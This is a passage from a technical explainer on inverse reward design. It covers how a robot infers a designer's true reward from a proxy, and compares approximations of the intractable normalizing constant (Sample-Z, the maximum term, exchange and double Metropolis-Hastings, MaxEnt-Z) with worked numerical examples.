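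The proposition holds only if the shift is equal for all trajectories. Features belong to squares, so a programmer would more naturally add a number to a feature on every square. If the task ended on arrival, the long route, with six squares, would then receive a larger total shift than the short route, with four, and both the robot's behaviour and the posterior could change. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by giving every task a fixed number of steps. A robot that arrives early stays at the target and keeps collecting features until the steps run out.

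The shift does affect a robot that uses the posterior to plan for the worst case among several candidate rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to pick a reference point for the rewards before they could plan this way.

### How many proxies lead to each route

So far each route has had exactly one proxy. But $\tilde Z$ sums over proxies rather than behaviours, so a route is counted once for every proxy that produces it.

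Suppose Alice chooses among ten proxies. If $n$ of them send the robot the long way and $m$ send it the short way, the odds of P over S after she writes a long-route proxy are

$$\frac{\tilde Z(S)}{\tilde Z(P)} = \frac{n + m\,e^{2}}{n + m\,e^{-2}}$$

at $\beta = 1$. With equal priors for P, Q and S, this gives:

| Proxies for the long route | Proxies for the short route | Odds of P over S | Posterior probability of S |
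|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7.4 | 0.063 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 9 | 30 | 0.016 |

When nine of the ten proxies produce the long route, a designer who barely minds grass will write one of the nine 55% of the time because there are so many, so seeing one is weak evidence that Alice minds grass. When only one of the ten produces the long route, the same designer writes it 1.5% of the time, so seeing it is strong evidence. Pitis names near-duplicate options, like the nine proxies here, as the main problem with the exponential rule.

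Alice picks numbers rather than choosing from ten given proxies, so the robot has to assume some range for them. The odds depend on that range, even when her proxy and the map stay the same. With dirt fixed at −1, a hard planner switches routes at a grass weight of −2. If the robot treats all grass weights from −4 to 0 as equally available to her, half of the range leads to each route and the odds are 7.4 again. If the range is −10 to 0, four-fifths of it leads to the long route and the odds drop to 2.8. For −100 to 0, they are 1.15.

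If the range has no limit, the odds go to one and the integral is infinite. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\tilde Z$ in Equation 2 as an integral over proxies, but don't give any limits. Ratner and colleagues assume that the proxy lies in the unit hypercube, meaning that each weight is between 0 and 1. In their grid-world study, people set the weights with sliders, which have a limited range.

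Even with the limits fixed, the odds of P over S depend on how we count the weights between them. For grass weights from −10 to −0.1, the odds are 2.7 if we spread the proxies evenly over the weights. They are 11.8 if we spread the proxies evenly over the logarithm of the weight's size, so that the step from −0.1 to −1 counts as much as the step from −1 to −10. An engineer who tries sizes of 0.1, then 1, then 10 is closer to the logarithmic version.

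In general, we need a measure $\mu$ that weights each proxy in the proxy set, and the likelihood is proportional to $\mu(\tilde w)\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)$. At $\beta = 0$ only $\mu$ is left, so $\mu$ describes the proxies a designer would write if they ignored how the robot behaves. This is an assumption about people and can't be derived mathematically.

Mindermann and colleagues partly avoid the difficulty by having the robot give the designer a short list of proxies and ask for the best one, so the set of proxies the designer chooses from is known exactly.

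### The likelihood as an exponential family

The robot doesn't need to know each proxy in the set, only how often each behaviour occurs. Let $\nu(\phi)$ be the share of the proxy set, measured by $\mu$, that produces the feature counts $\phi$. The probability that a designer with true weights $w$ writes some proxy with counts $\tilde\phi$ is then

$$P(\tilde\phi \mid w) = \frac{\nu(\tilde\phi)\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\sum_\phi \nu(\phi)\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi)}.$$

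For a continuous range of counts, the sum becomes an integral. The probability of Alice's particular proxy differs from this only by a factor that doesn't depend on $w$, so the posterior is the same.

Statisticians call a distribution of this form an exponential family, with parameter $\beta w$, feature counts as the data, and baseline $\nu$. The denominator is $\tilde Z(w)$, up to a constant factor that cancels, written as a sum over the behaviours that proxies can produce. The training environment, the planner and the proxy set enter only through $\nu$, which does not depend on the true reward.

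The form is useful because the slope of the logarithm of the likelihood is simple:

$$\nabla_w \log P(\tilde\phi \mid w) = \beta\left(\tilde\phi - \bar\phi(w)\right),$$

where $\bar\phi(w)$ is the average of the feature counts over all the proxies that designers with true weights $w$ would write. The average comes from $\tilde Z$; without it, the slope would be $\beta\tilde\phi$ for every candidate.

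On the two-route map with one proxy per route, designers with true reward P choose proxies whose routes cross 5.52 squares of dirt and 0.24 of grass on average. Alice's proxy gives 6 and 0. Because her route has more dirt and less grass than the average, raising the weight on dirt or lowering the weight on grass makes her proxy more likely. The slope for lava is zero because neither route touches it.

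How little a single proxy can reveal on so small a map is now easy to see. The long route has four more squares of dirt than the short one and two fewer of grass, so the likelihood depends on the true weights only through

$$4w_{\text{dirt}} - 2w_{\text{grass}},$$

which is the advantage of the long route. It equals 2 for P. It also equals 2 for someone with weights of 0 on dirt and −1 on grass, and for someone with −2 and −5, and Alice's proxy can't separate the three. Larger values always make her proxy more likely, so only the prior keeps the robot from concluding that she hates grass without limit.

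### Doubly intractable

On real problems, the robot can't add up $\tilde Z$ term by term. Murray and colleagues coined the name *doubly intractable* for posteriors with this problem. Bayesian inference is normally difficult because nobody can compute the evidence, so statisticians sample instead, and a sampler gives exact answers only after infinitely many steps. In a doubly intractable problem, each step also requires the ratio of two values of $\tilde Z$, which nobody can compute. *On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* (2013) states that the evidence and normalizing constants like $\tilde Z$ are both intractable, but that the evidence generally causes no problem for inference.

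Inverse reward design is harder still because each term of the sum also needs a plan. In the models that Murray and colleagues have in mind, such as networks of variables that influence one another, each term is easy to compute and the only difficulty is the number of terms. The double intractability in inverse reward design comes from the size of the proxy set. An infinite set would make the problem doubly intractable even if planning took no computation, whereas a set of ten proxies would need only ten plans and so would be tractable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Ratner and colleagues both introduce the phrase "doubly intractable" right after mentioning planning, which makes it sound as if planning were the second layer.

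One exact evaluation of $\tilde Z(w)$ requires one plan for each proxy. If each weight can take ten values, three features give 1,000 proxies and ten features give 10 billion. At a millisecond per plan, 10 billion take about 116 days. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use 50 features in their harder experiments, which would give $10^{50}$ proxies.

The robot doesn't have to plan again for each candidate true reward, because the true reward doesn't affect a proxy's feature counts. Mindermann and colleagues therefore compute trajectories once for each proxy, store them, and reuse them for every true reward. They also point out that the evidence needs no further planning. Suppose a sampler makes 5,000 steps with 10,000 proxies in the set. Planning again at every step would require 50 million plans, and storing the results reduces this to 10,000. The 50 million multiplications of weights by counts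 remain, but they take little compute.

Storing the result of planning for each proxy reward avoids repeated planning but doesn't reduce the number of proxies. Mindermann and colleagues cut the space of rewards from a million to 10,000 so that they could run inverse reward design exactly, as a comparison for their own method. Planning was quick in their environments, which were a choice among 100 flights and a ten-by-ten grid. For a robot that learns its behaviour by trial and error, each of the 10,000 plans would require a separate training run.

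Many proxies lead to the same behaviour, so with a hard planner even an infinite proxy set may produce only a few distinct feature counts. On the two-route map, the integral over all grass weights from −10 to 0 reduces to two terms, one multiplied by 8 and the other by 2. But we had to know that the behaviour switches at −2 to find these factors. With many features, the boundaries between behaviours are surfaces in a high-dimensional space, and measuring the regions between them is also hard.

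The alternative is to put an estimate of $\tilde Z$ into the Metropolis ratio. Murray and colleagues note that this can give useful results, but warn that the sampler then no longer converges to the correct posterior, however long it runs.

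## Approximating the constant by sampling

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues estimate $\tilde Z$ from a random sample of proxies, a method they call *Sample-Z*. They plan with each proxy in the sample and replace the integral over all proxies with a sum over the sampled ones. The sum has a different scale from the integral, but the scale is the same for every candidate and cancels. The estimate was accurate enough to keep the robot out of the lava on their simpler test maps.

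### Planning once and reusing the results

Together with the Metropolis sampler that Ratner and colleagues use, the method runs as follows:

1. Draw $N$ proxies at random from the proxy set.
2. Plan with each of them in the training environment and store the feature counts $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_N$. Plan with Alice's proxy too, and store $\tilde\phi$.
3. Start at some candidate $w$ for the true reward and add up $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_i)$ over the stored counts.
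4. Pick a nearby candidate $w'$ and compute its sum from the same stored counts.
5. Put the two sums into the Metropolis ratio in place of $\tilde Z(w)$ and $\tilde Z(w')$, and move to $w'$ or stay.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5, and record the robot's candidate each time. The records approximate the posterior.

Ratner and colleagues average the terms instead of summing them, which doesn't change the ratio. Step 1 uses their assumption that proxies lie in the unit hypercube. For their robot arm, an optimization-based motion planner carries out step 2.

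All the planning happens in step 2, so 100 sampled proxies and 5,000 Metropolis steps require only 101 plans. In one experiment, Mindermann and colleagues store plans for a random pool of 100 proxies and use those plans to update beliefs about a million candidate rewards. They argue that discarding the other proxies loses little, because most behaviours remain in the pool.

The behaviours missing from the sample can matter a great deal. On the two-route map with grass weights from −10 to 0, four-fifths of the proxies lead to the long route, and the exact odds of P over S are 2.8 at $\beta = 1$. If the robot samples only five proxies, all five lead to the long route about a third of the time. The robot then has no alternative to compare Alice's choice with, so its odds stay at one and it learns nothing from her proxy.

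### Adding the candidate's own behaviour

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add one more term to the sum, for the behaviour the robot would show if the candidate $w$ were itself the proxy. If $\phi_w$ stands for the feature counts of that behaviour, their Equation 3 is

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_w) + \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_i).$$

They report this as an empirical finding and don't explain it. A plausible reason is that, with a hard planner, no proxy leads to behaviour that scores higher under the true reward $w$ than $w$ itself does. The added term is therefore the largest that $\tilde Z(w)$ can contain, and a random sample may well miss it. Including it also keeps the estimated likelihood from exceeding one, since the term for Alice's proxy can't be larger.

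Here is how the extra term changes the odds in the five-proxy example, where the exact answer is 2.8:

| Long-route proxies among the five | Chance of this sample | Odds of P over S from the sample alone | Odds with each candidate's own term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 41% | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 20% | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 5% | 10.0 | 9.3 |

The extra term helps most when all five proxies lead to the long route, because it adds the short route, which S favours, to the comparison. When the sample already has the right proportions, the extra term makes the estimate worse.

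With a soft planner, the candidate's own behaviour is no longer the best available. A robot with weights $2w$ has the same preferences as one with weights $w$ but follows them more strictly, and so earns more true reward. If the candidate lies outside the proxy set, as in Mindermann and colleagues' experiments with complicated true rewards, the term may describe behaviour that no available proxy produces.

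The extra term also removes much of the benefit of storing plans. The robot needs $\phi_w$ for every candidate it visits, so 5,000 Metropolis steps require about 5,000 further plans. One way to avoid this is to consider only a fixed list of candidates and plan with each in advance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues print the extra term differently in different versions of the paper. One preprint has $w^\top\phi_w$ with no exponential. The conference version has $\exp(w^\top\phi_w)$, apparently without $\beta$. The form above, with both the exponential and $\beta$, is from what appears to be a revised preprint.

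The missing exponential must be a slip. Under P on the two-route map, the best route has a reward of −6 and the exponentials of the two routes add up to only 0.0028, so the printed formula would make the constant negative and give Alice's proxy a negative probability. It would also break Proposition 1, which says that shifting the features leaves the posterior unchanged. Adding $\phi_0$ to every trajectory's features multiplies every exponential in the sum by $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_0)$, but it only adds $w^\top\phi_0$ to the term without an exponential, so the factor no longer cancels. The conference version has a milder form of this fault, since its extra term gains a factor of $\exp(w^\top\phi_0)$, which matches the others only when $\beta = 1$.

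### When the sample misses the best behaviour

A larger example shows how big the errors can get. Suppose the robot samples 100 proxies. For some candidate, 1% of the proxy set produces the best behaviour, and every other proxy produces behaviour whose reward is lower by the same amount, with $\beta$ times this gap equal to 10. Measured relative to the best behaviour, each proxy that produces it contributes 1 to the sum, and each of the others contributes $e^{-10} \approx 0.000045$.

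A perfectly representative sample would contain one proxy of the best kind, and its sum would be about 1.0045. But a random sample contains none with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. The sum is then 0.0045, which is 221 times too small and makes the candidate's likelihood 221 times too large. Adding the candidate's own term raises the sum to the correct value of 1.0045.

The repair works so well here because of the particular numbers in this example. Adding a term with a weight of one to a sum over 100 proxies amounts to guessing that about 1% of the proxy set produces the candidate's best behaviour. If the true share is 0.01%, the sum should be 0.0145, and the sample misses the best behaviour 99% of the time. When it does, the constant is 3.2 times too small without the extra term and about 69 times too large with it, so adding the term makes the robot nearly rule out the candidate when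 it shouldn't.

Even in the 1% case, the extra term makes the estimate of the constant too high whenever the sample already contains the best behaviour. If that behaviour appears once, which also happens 37% of the time, the term doubles the estimate, which is still a much smaller error than a factor of 221.

Small shares are likely when there are many features. If a candidate's best behaviour requires the right sign on each of ten weights, and both signs are equally common in the proxy set, only one proxy in 1,024 produces it. The robot needs 299 proxies for a 95% chance of including a behaviour with a share of 1%, and about 30,000 if the share is 0.01%.

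### Dividing by a noisy estimate

The plain sample average, without the extra term, is an unbiased estimate of the average over the proxy set, meaning that its errors average out over all the samples the robot might draw. But the likelihood is divided by this estimate, which makes the likelihood too large on average. An estimate that is 50% too low doubles the likelihood, while one that is 50% too high reduces it by only a third.

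The bias depends on how unequal the terms are, and a large $\beta$ makes them very unequal. The following table keeps the share at 1% and the sample at 100 proxies:

| $\beta$ × gap in reward | How many times too small the constant is if the sample misses the best behaviour | How many times too large the likelihood is on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.0003 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 221 | 81 |
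| 20 | 4.9 million | 1.8 million |

When $\beta$ is small, all the behaviours contribute similar amounts to the constant, so almost any sample gives a good estimate. When $\beta$ is large, nearly the whole constant comes from the few proxies whose behaviours score highest under the candidate reward, and the estimate depends on whether the sample includes one of them.

Including the candidate's own term limits this error. With a share of 0.01% and a product of 20, a sample that misses the best behaviour makes the estimated constant about 49,000 times too small without the term and 100 times too large with it. At a product of 10, however, including the term makes the error larger, so whether to include it depends on how competent the robot assumes designers are.

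These errors affect the posterior only when they differ between candidates. P and Q rank the two routes identically, so the stored sample gives them the same sum and any error cancels. Errors do the most harm when the robot compares candidates that favour different behaviours, and these are the comparisons for which Alice's proxy is informative.

Running the Metropolis sampler for longer doesn't bring the result closer to the real posterior either; only sampling more proxies does. Because the robot reuses one stored sample of proxies, it makes the same error every time it returns to a candidate, so the sampler converges to the posterior that would be correct if those proxies were the only ones Alice could have written. With the extra terms, it converges to a slightly different distribution.

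*On Russian Roulette Estimates for Bayesian Inference with Doubly-Intractable Likelihoods* removes the bias by writing $1/\tilde Z$ as an infinite series that needs only independent, unbiased estimates of $\tilde Z$. The method cuts the series off at a random point and reweights the terms so that the result is correct on average. Some of these results can be negative, which complicates the sampler. Another drawback for proxy rewards is that each independent estimate of $\tilde Z$ needs fresh proxies and therefore fresh plans.

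### Leaving the constant out or keeping only its largest term

Hoegerman and Losey compare several ways of handling the constant when robots learn from demonstrations and corrections. Their constant is a sum over trajectories instead of proxies. The simplest method is to leave it out, which their Propositions 1 and 2 justify only under the narrow conditions described earlier.

Another shortcut replaces the constant with its largest term. For proxy rewards and a hard planner, the largest term is the candidate's own, so the posterior becomes

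$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(w)\,\exp\left(-\beta\,(w^\top\phi_w - w^\top\tilde\phi)\right).$$

The difference in brackets is the *regret*, the amount by which the behaviour from Alice's proxy falls short of the best possible behaviour if $w$ is the true reward. The larger the regret, the less plausible the candidate. The maximum approximation is also Equation 3 with no sampled proxies, so Sample-Z with the candidate's term is a mixture of the maximum approximation and plain sampling. If the sample misses the best behaviour, the candidate's term dominates when $\beta$ is large and the sampled terms dominate when $\beta$ is small.

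Hoegerman and Losey's Proposition 3 states that the error from using the maximum goes to zero as $\beta$ grows. Their proof assumes that one trajectory is strictly better than all the others. As $\beta$ increases, the exponential of the best trajectory's reward outgrows the combined exponentials of any finite number of worse trajectories, so the constant becomes proportional to the maximum.

In the cup example, using the maximum is much more accurate than leaving out the constant. With the cup held exactly horizontal and $\beta = 1$, it gives "horizontal" a probability of 83%, compared with 95% with the exact constant and 3% with none.

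The same example shows a limit to the proposition. Angles are continuous, and the "horizontal" reward falls off five times as steeply as the "vertical" one, so fewer angles are nearly as good as its best. The maximum ignores this difference. When $\beta$ is large, its odds for "horizontal" are therefore too low by a factor of five, and increasing $\beta$ further does not remove the error. This hardly matters for almost every demonstration, because the odds are thousands to one for or against "horizontal" and the robot's belief still converges. But if the person holds the cup 15 degrees from horizontal, the two rewards fit equally well apart from this factor. The exact probability of "horizontal" then approaches 83% as $\beta$ grows, while the maximum gives 50%.

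For proxy rewards, the corresponding factor is the share of the proxy set that produces each candidate's best behaviour. On the two-route map with grass weights from −10 to 0, the maximum gives odds of 7.4 for P over S, while the exact odds are 2.8. The maximum still gives 7.4 when the range is −100 to 0, because it treats each behaviour as if equally many proxies produced it. Someone who doubts that the robot could know the proxy set might count this insensitivity to the range as an advantage, but treating the behaviours this way is still an assumption about the proxies designers write, though a less visible one.

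In Proposition 4, Hoegerman and Losey argue that as $\beta$ grows, the maximum approximates the constant at least as well as sampling, because a finite sample can miss the best trajectory, whose term then makes up nearly all of the constant. In their cup example, with 100 runs of ten sampled trajectories each, sampling was more accurate at $\beta = 0.5$ and the maximum was more accurate at $\beta = 5$. They find that the value of $\beta$ at which the maximum becomes more accurate depends on the problem.

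### The exchange algorithm

Murray and colleagues' *exchange algorithm* avoids estimating the constant by using simulated data at each step to make the constants cancel. For proxy rewards, these data would be a proxy written by a simulated designer.

Suppose the robot is at candidate $w$ and considers a move to $w'$. It simulates a designer whose true reward is $w'$, and this designer writes a proxy $v$ with the probabilities in Equation 1. The robot then moves to $w'$ with probability $\min(1, a)$, where

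$$a = \frac{P(w')\;P(\tilde w \mid w')\;P(v \mid w)}{P(w)\;P(\tilde w \mid w)\;P(v \mid w')}.$$

The numerator matches Alice's proxy with $w'$ and the simulated one with $w$, and the denominator matches them the other way round. Writing out the likelihoods gives

$$a = \frac{P(w')}{P(w)}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta w'^\top\tilde\phi}\;e^{\beta w^\top\phi_v}}{e^{\beta w^\top\tilde\phi}\;e^{\beta w'^\top\phi_v}}\cdot\frac{\tilde Z(w)\,\tilde Z(w')}{\tilde Z(w')\,\tilde Z(w)}.$$

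Each constant now appears once above and once below the line, so the last fraction is one. What remains is

$$a = \frac{P(w')}{P(w)}\,\exp\left(\beta\,(w'-w)^\top(\tilde\phi-\phi_v)\right).$$

The robot can compute this from the feature counts of two proxies. The result favours a move to $w'$ if $w'$ gives more weight than $w$ to the features with higher counts in Alice's behaviour than in the simulated designer's.

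A Metropolis sampler reaches the correct posterior if, once there, it moves from $w$ to $w'$ as often as it moves back. If the robot is equally likely to propose either move, the rate of moves from $w$ to $w'$ with a simulated proxy $v$ is proportional to the smaller of the two products in the fraction for $a$. Swapping $w$ and $w'$ swaps the products, which leaves the smaller one unchanged. The rates in the two directions are therefore equal for every $v$, even though the robot never computes a constant.

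We can check this on the two-route map with one proxy per route and $\beta = 1$. A robot at P considers S and simulates a designer with true reward S. With probability 0.119, this designer writes the long-route proxy, as Alice did, and $a = 1$. With probability 0.881, the designer writes the short-route proxy, and $a = e^{-4} \approx 0.018$. The chance of moving is 0.119 + 0.881 × 0.018 ≈ 0.135, which matches the 13.5% that the exact constants gave earlier. On most problems, the exchange algorithm accepts fewer moves than a sampler that knows the constants, so it needs more steps.

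The hard part is simulating the designer. To draw $v$ with exactly the right probabilities, the robot seems to need $\tilde Z(w')$, which it is trying to avoid computing. It could draw $v$ from a stored pool of proxies, but then it could also compute the constant by summing over the pool, and the exchange algorithm would have no advantage over Sample-Z without the extra term.

### Double Metropolis-Hastings

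*Double Metropolis-Hastings*, which Hoegerman and Losey take from the statistics literature, replaces the exact draw with a short sampler inside each step of the main one. For proxy rewards, the inner sampler would start at Alice's proxy and try small changes to it. It would accept a change from $v$ to $v'$ with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \exp\left(\beta\, w'^\top(\phi_{v'}-\phi_v)\right)\right).$$

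The candidate $w'$ stays fixed while the inner sampler runs, so $\tilde Z(w')$ cancels. After enough changes, the proxy is close to one that a designer with true reward $w'$ would write, and the robot uses it as the simulated proxy in the exchange formula. The result is approximate because the inner sampler stops after a finite number of changes.

Hoegerman and Losey included the method in their simulations with the box, the door and the coffee. They simulated people at two levels of competence, $\beta = 5$ and $\beta = 25$, because people below that range acted almost at random and people above it always chose the best trajectory. They measured error as the distance between the true weights and the mean of the robot's posterior. Double Metropolis-Hastings had the smallest error in every task at both levels. For the box with $\beta = 5$, its advantage was clearest over leaving out the constant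 ($t(99) = 7.8$) and less clear over the maximum (3.7) and sampling (3.0).

They also ran a study in which ten people physically corrected a robot arm as it pressed a button, offered someone coffee or pushed a box. The participants first watched the motion they were supposed to teach, so the researchers knew the true reward. Each person gave corrections for three different rewards in each task. Double Metropolis-Hastings again led to smaller errors in the weights than the other three methods, and the learned motions had lower regret ($p < 0.001$ for each comparison).

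Those comparisons use versions of the methods that treat a person's corrections as connected, since people often fix what their last correction got wrong. Modelling this connection also reduced the error. The paper reports $p < 0.001$ for that effect, but its reported statistic, $F(1, 29) = 10.1$, corresponds to $p \approx 0.004$.

For several independent demonstrations, the paper's formula uses one simulated trajectory and counts it once for each real demonstration. The constants still cancel, but the argument about equal flows holds only if each demonstration has its own simulated trajectory. Suppose someone demonstrates the long route three times on the two-route map, and the two routes are the only options. The exact odds of P over S are $e^6 \approx 403$. With one simulated trajectory counted three times, the sampler settles at odds of about 8.4, only slightly above the exact odds of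 7.4 for a single demonstration. The simulated people gave three demonstrations each, so their results come from a method that differs from the exchange algorithm even with a perfect inner sampler. The problem doesn't arise with a single proxy reward, because there is only one observation to match.

### The cost in plans

Planning is the main factor in how much of this carries over to proxy rewards. When a robot learns from demonstrations, computing each term of the constant requires only the reward of a trajectory. On the cup example, double Metropolis-Hastings took just 20% longer than sampling or the maximum for the same number of steps. With proxy rewards, each change in the inner sampler produces a new proxy, and the robot has to plan with that proxy to compute the feature counts.

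One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to discuss the complexity of their approximations. The published paper names planning as the bottleneck without counting plans. The counts below are for 5,000 Metropolis steps, 100 sampled proxies and, for double Metropolis-Hastings, 20 inner changes per step:

| Method | Plans, roughly | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the constant | 1 | Favours candidates that assign high reward to everything |
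| Sampled proxies only | 100 | Can miss a candidate's best behaviour |
| Sample-Z with the candidate's term | 5,100 | Assumes a share of about 1 in 100 for that behaviour |
| Largest term only | 5,000 | Ignores how many proxies produce each behaviour |
| Double Metropolis-Hastings | 100,000 | Inner sampler stops early |

The exchange approach is the most attractive in theory but requires the most computation here. If the robot can compute 100,000 plans, it can also run plain Sample-Z with 100,000 proxies, which would almost always include a behaviour with a share of 0.01%. Double Metropolis-Hastings would be better only if the important behaviours were even rarer and the inner sampler could find them through small changes to Alice's proxy. Hoegerman and Losey's experiments don't test this, since none of their robots learned from a proxy reward.

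Other researchers have tried to reduce the planning that Bayesian reward inference needs. *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) avoids computing the long-term value of every action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many states. It estimates the likelihood with a kernel density, which gives an observation a higher probability when more known examples lie close to it. The paper proves that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that are equivalent to the expert's. A similar estimate for proxy rewards could use a library of simulated designers, each with a known true reward and a proxy. The robot would need to plan to build the library, but it could do all of this planning in advance.

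A more recent approach trains a neural network to produce the approximate posterior. The *MAVRL* page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes code for an ICML 2026 paper that does this for four kinds of feedback: preferences, demonstrations, ratings and decisions to stop the robot. The network learns from all four through a single training objective that includes a likelihood for each. Extending it to proxy rewards would require adding a designer likelihood, and training would still need some way to handle $\tilde Z$.

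## The maximum-entropy approximation and how it compared with sampling

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' second approximation, *MaxEnt-Z*, replaces the integral over proxies with an integral over trajectories. The robot plans with Alice's proxy in the training environment and treats the resulting behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it. It can then use the normalizing constant of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which is easier to compute than $\tilde Z$ and doesn't require a list of the proxies she might have written.

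### Learning rewards from demonstrations

A robot that matches a demonstrator's feature counts does as well as the demonstrator. But many different mixtures of behaviour have the same counts, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart and colleagues choose the mixture with the highest entropy, which is the same principle that Jeon and colleagues later used to derive the exponential rule for choices. Where actions have certain outcomes, the result is

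$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'}\exp(w^\top\phi(\xi'))}.$$

This is the soft planner's rule. The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory in the environment, so the probability of each trajectory depends on the rewards of all the others. Some other models have a person choose among actions one step at a time. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three routes from A to B that earn the same reward, two of which share their first stretch. The step-by-step model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, while the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

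The robot learns the weights by finding those that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the logarithm of that probability, per demonstration, is the average feature counts of the demonstrations minus the feature counts the soft planner produces with weights $w$. If people cross less grass than the soft planner does with the current weights, the robot lowers the weight on grass. At the best weights, the two sets of counts are equal.

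The sum over trajectories looks as hopeless as the sum over proxies. On a grid with four moves and 20 steps, there are $4^{20}$ sequences of moves, or about 1.1 trillion. However, trajectories overlap, so the robot can add them up without listing them:

1. Give every square the value 1 at the last step.
2. Go back one step. For each square, multiply the exponential of its reward by the value of the square that each move leads to, and add up the results for all the moves.
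3. Repeat until the first step. The value of the starting square is then the sum over all trajectories.

On a grid of 100 squares, this takes about 8,000 small calculations. $\tilde Z$ has no such shortcut, because proxies with similar weights don't share parts of a plan the way trajectories share squares.

The method also worked on real behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers and modelled Pittsburgh's roads as an environment with over 300,000 states. On trips held out from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 75.3% for a rival learning method and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues summed over a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of all paths. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later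 presented an exact algorithm that learned rewards better than the approximate ones and scaled to a large set of driving data.

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the formula above is only approximate, because it assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour. A later variant, maximum *causal* entropy, accounts for the fact that a person can't know in advance how chance events will turn out. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning at the time. The examples below involve no chance, so the two variants agree on them.

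### Equation 4 and the imagined demonstrations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into an approximation for proxy rewards in their Equation 4:

$$Z(w) = \left(\int_\xi \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\right)^{\beta}, \qquad \hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}.$$

The printed equation doesn't include a prior, so a robot that has a prior over $w$ multiplies the fraction by $P(w)$. On a map with finitely many trajectories, the integral is the sum from the previous formula.

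The numerator is also something raised to the power $\beta$, so the fraction equals

$$\left(\frac{\exp(w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\int_\xi \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Suppose that someone gives $m$ independent demonstrations whose average feature counts are $\tilde\phi$. Their joint probability is the product of the soft planner's probabilities for each one, which equals this expression with $m$ in place of $\beta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the robot as pretending that it received $\beta$ demonstrations of the proxy's behaviour and then running ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. A larger $\beta$ means that the robot treats Alice as a better reward designer, so it acts as if it had received more demonstrations.

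The robot needs only the average counts from these demonstrations, so it doesn't generate them. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and Alice writes a proxy with the weights of candidate P on the two-route map. The soft planner takes the long route 88% of the time, so the five imaginary demonstrations contain 4.4 trips by the long route and 0.6 by the short one. The formula allows fractional trips, and $\beta$ needn't be a whole number either.

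With MaxEnt-Z, the robot plans once with Alice's proxy and then runs one backward pass for every candidate true reward. A run of 5,000 Metropolis steps therefore takes about 5,000 passes, much the same as Sample-Z takes when its sample includes each candidate's own behaviour. But MaxEnt-Z doesn't use a random sample, so it can't miss an important behaviour by chance.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues justify the approximation with the idea behind the whole method, that a proxy only indicates which behaviour is good in the training environment. They also prove that, as in the exact model, adding the same vector $\phi_0$ to every trajectory's features leaves the posterior unchanged. (This requires the power $\beta$ on the integral, since the numerator changes by a factor of $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_0)$.) The shared property is weak evidence that the two posteriors are close, because the approximation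 that keeps only the largest term also has it and can give quite different odds from the exact model. The paper gives no bound on the error of MaxEnt-Z.

### The two changes from the exact model

The exact model compares Alice's proxy with other proxies, while MaxEnt-Z compares the behaviour her proxy produces with every trajectory the robot could take. Some of these trajectories, such as the pointless detour of seven dirt squares that lowered the likelihood of a demonstration earlier, would never result from a sensible proxy.

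One advantage of this change is that MaxEnt-Z doesn't use the range of grass weights that the robot assumes for Alice's proxies. Nobody knows the right range, and widening it lowered the exact odds of P over S on the two-route map from 7.4 to 1.15. With a hard planner and $\beta = 1$, MaxEnt-Z gives odds of 7.4 whatever the range, because it takes its alternatives from the training environment, which the robot knows, and the map has two routes. The disadvantage is that the robot has to treat Alice as someone who steers, although she wrote a reward function.

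The approximation also moves $\beta$, which is inside each exponential of the sum in the exact model, as in $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_v)$, but is a power outside the integral in Equation 4. Raising $\beta$ therefore makes the designer more careful in the exact model, while in the approximation it adds more demonstrations from an equally careless designer. For example, with a hard planner, one proxy per route and $\beta = 5$, a designer with P's weights makes a single choice in the exact model and favours the long route by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to one. Under MaxEnt-Z, the same designer makes five choices and favours the long route by only 7.4 to one in each, so the probability of choosing it all five times is $0.881^5$, or 53%.

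When $\beta = 1$, it makes no difference whether $\beta$ is inside or outside. If the planner is also hard and there is exactly one proxy for each trajectory, MaxEnt-Z is the exact model. Larger maps are unlikely to have one proxy for each trajectory, because most trajectories wander and aren't optimal for any proxy.

### Why the approximation peaks at the proxy

With a soft planner, MaxEnt-Z always considers the weights that Alice wrote to be among the most likely true weights. This follows from the slope of its log likelihood. If $\hat\phi(w)$ stands for the feature counts that the soft planner produces with weights $w$, the slope is

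$$\nabla_w \log \hat P(\tilde w \mid w) = \beta\left(\tilde\phi - \hat\phi(w)\right),$$

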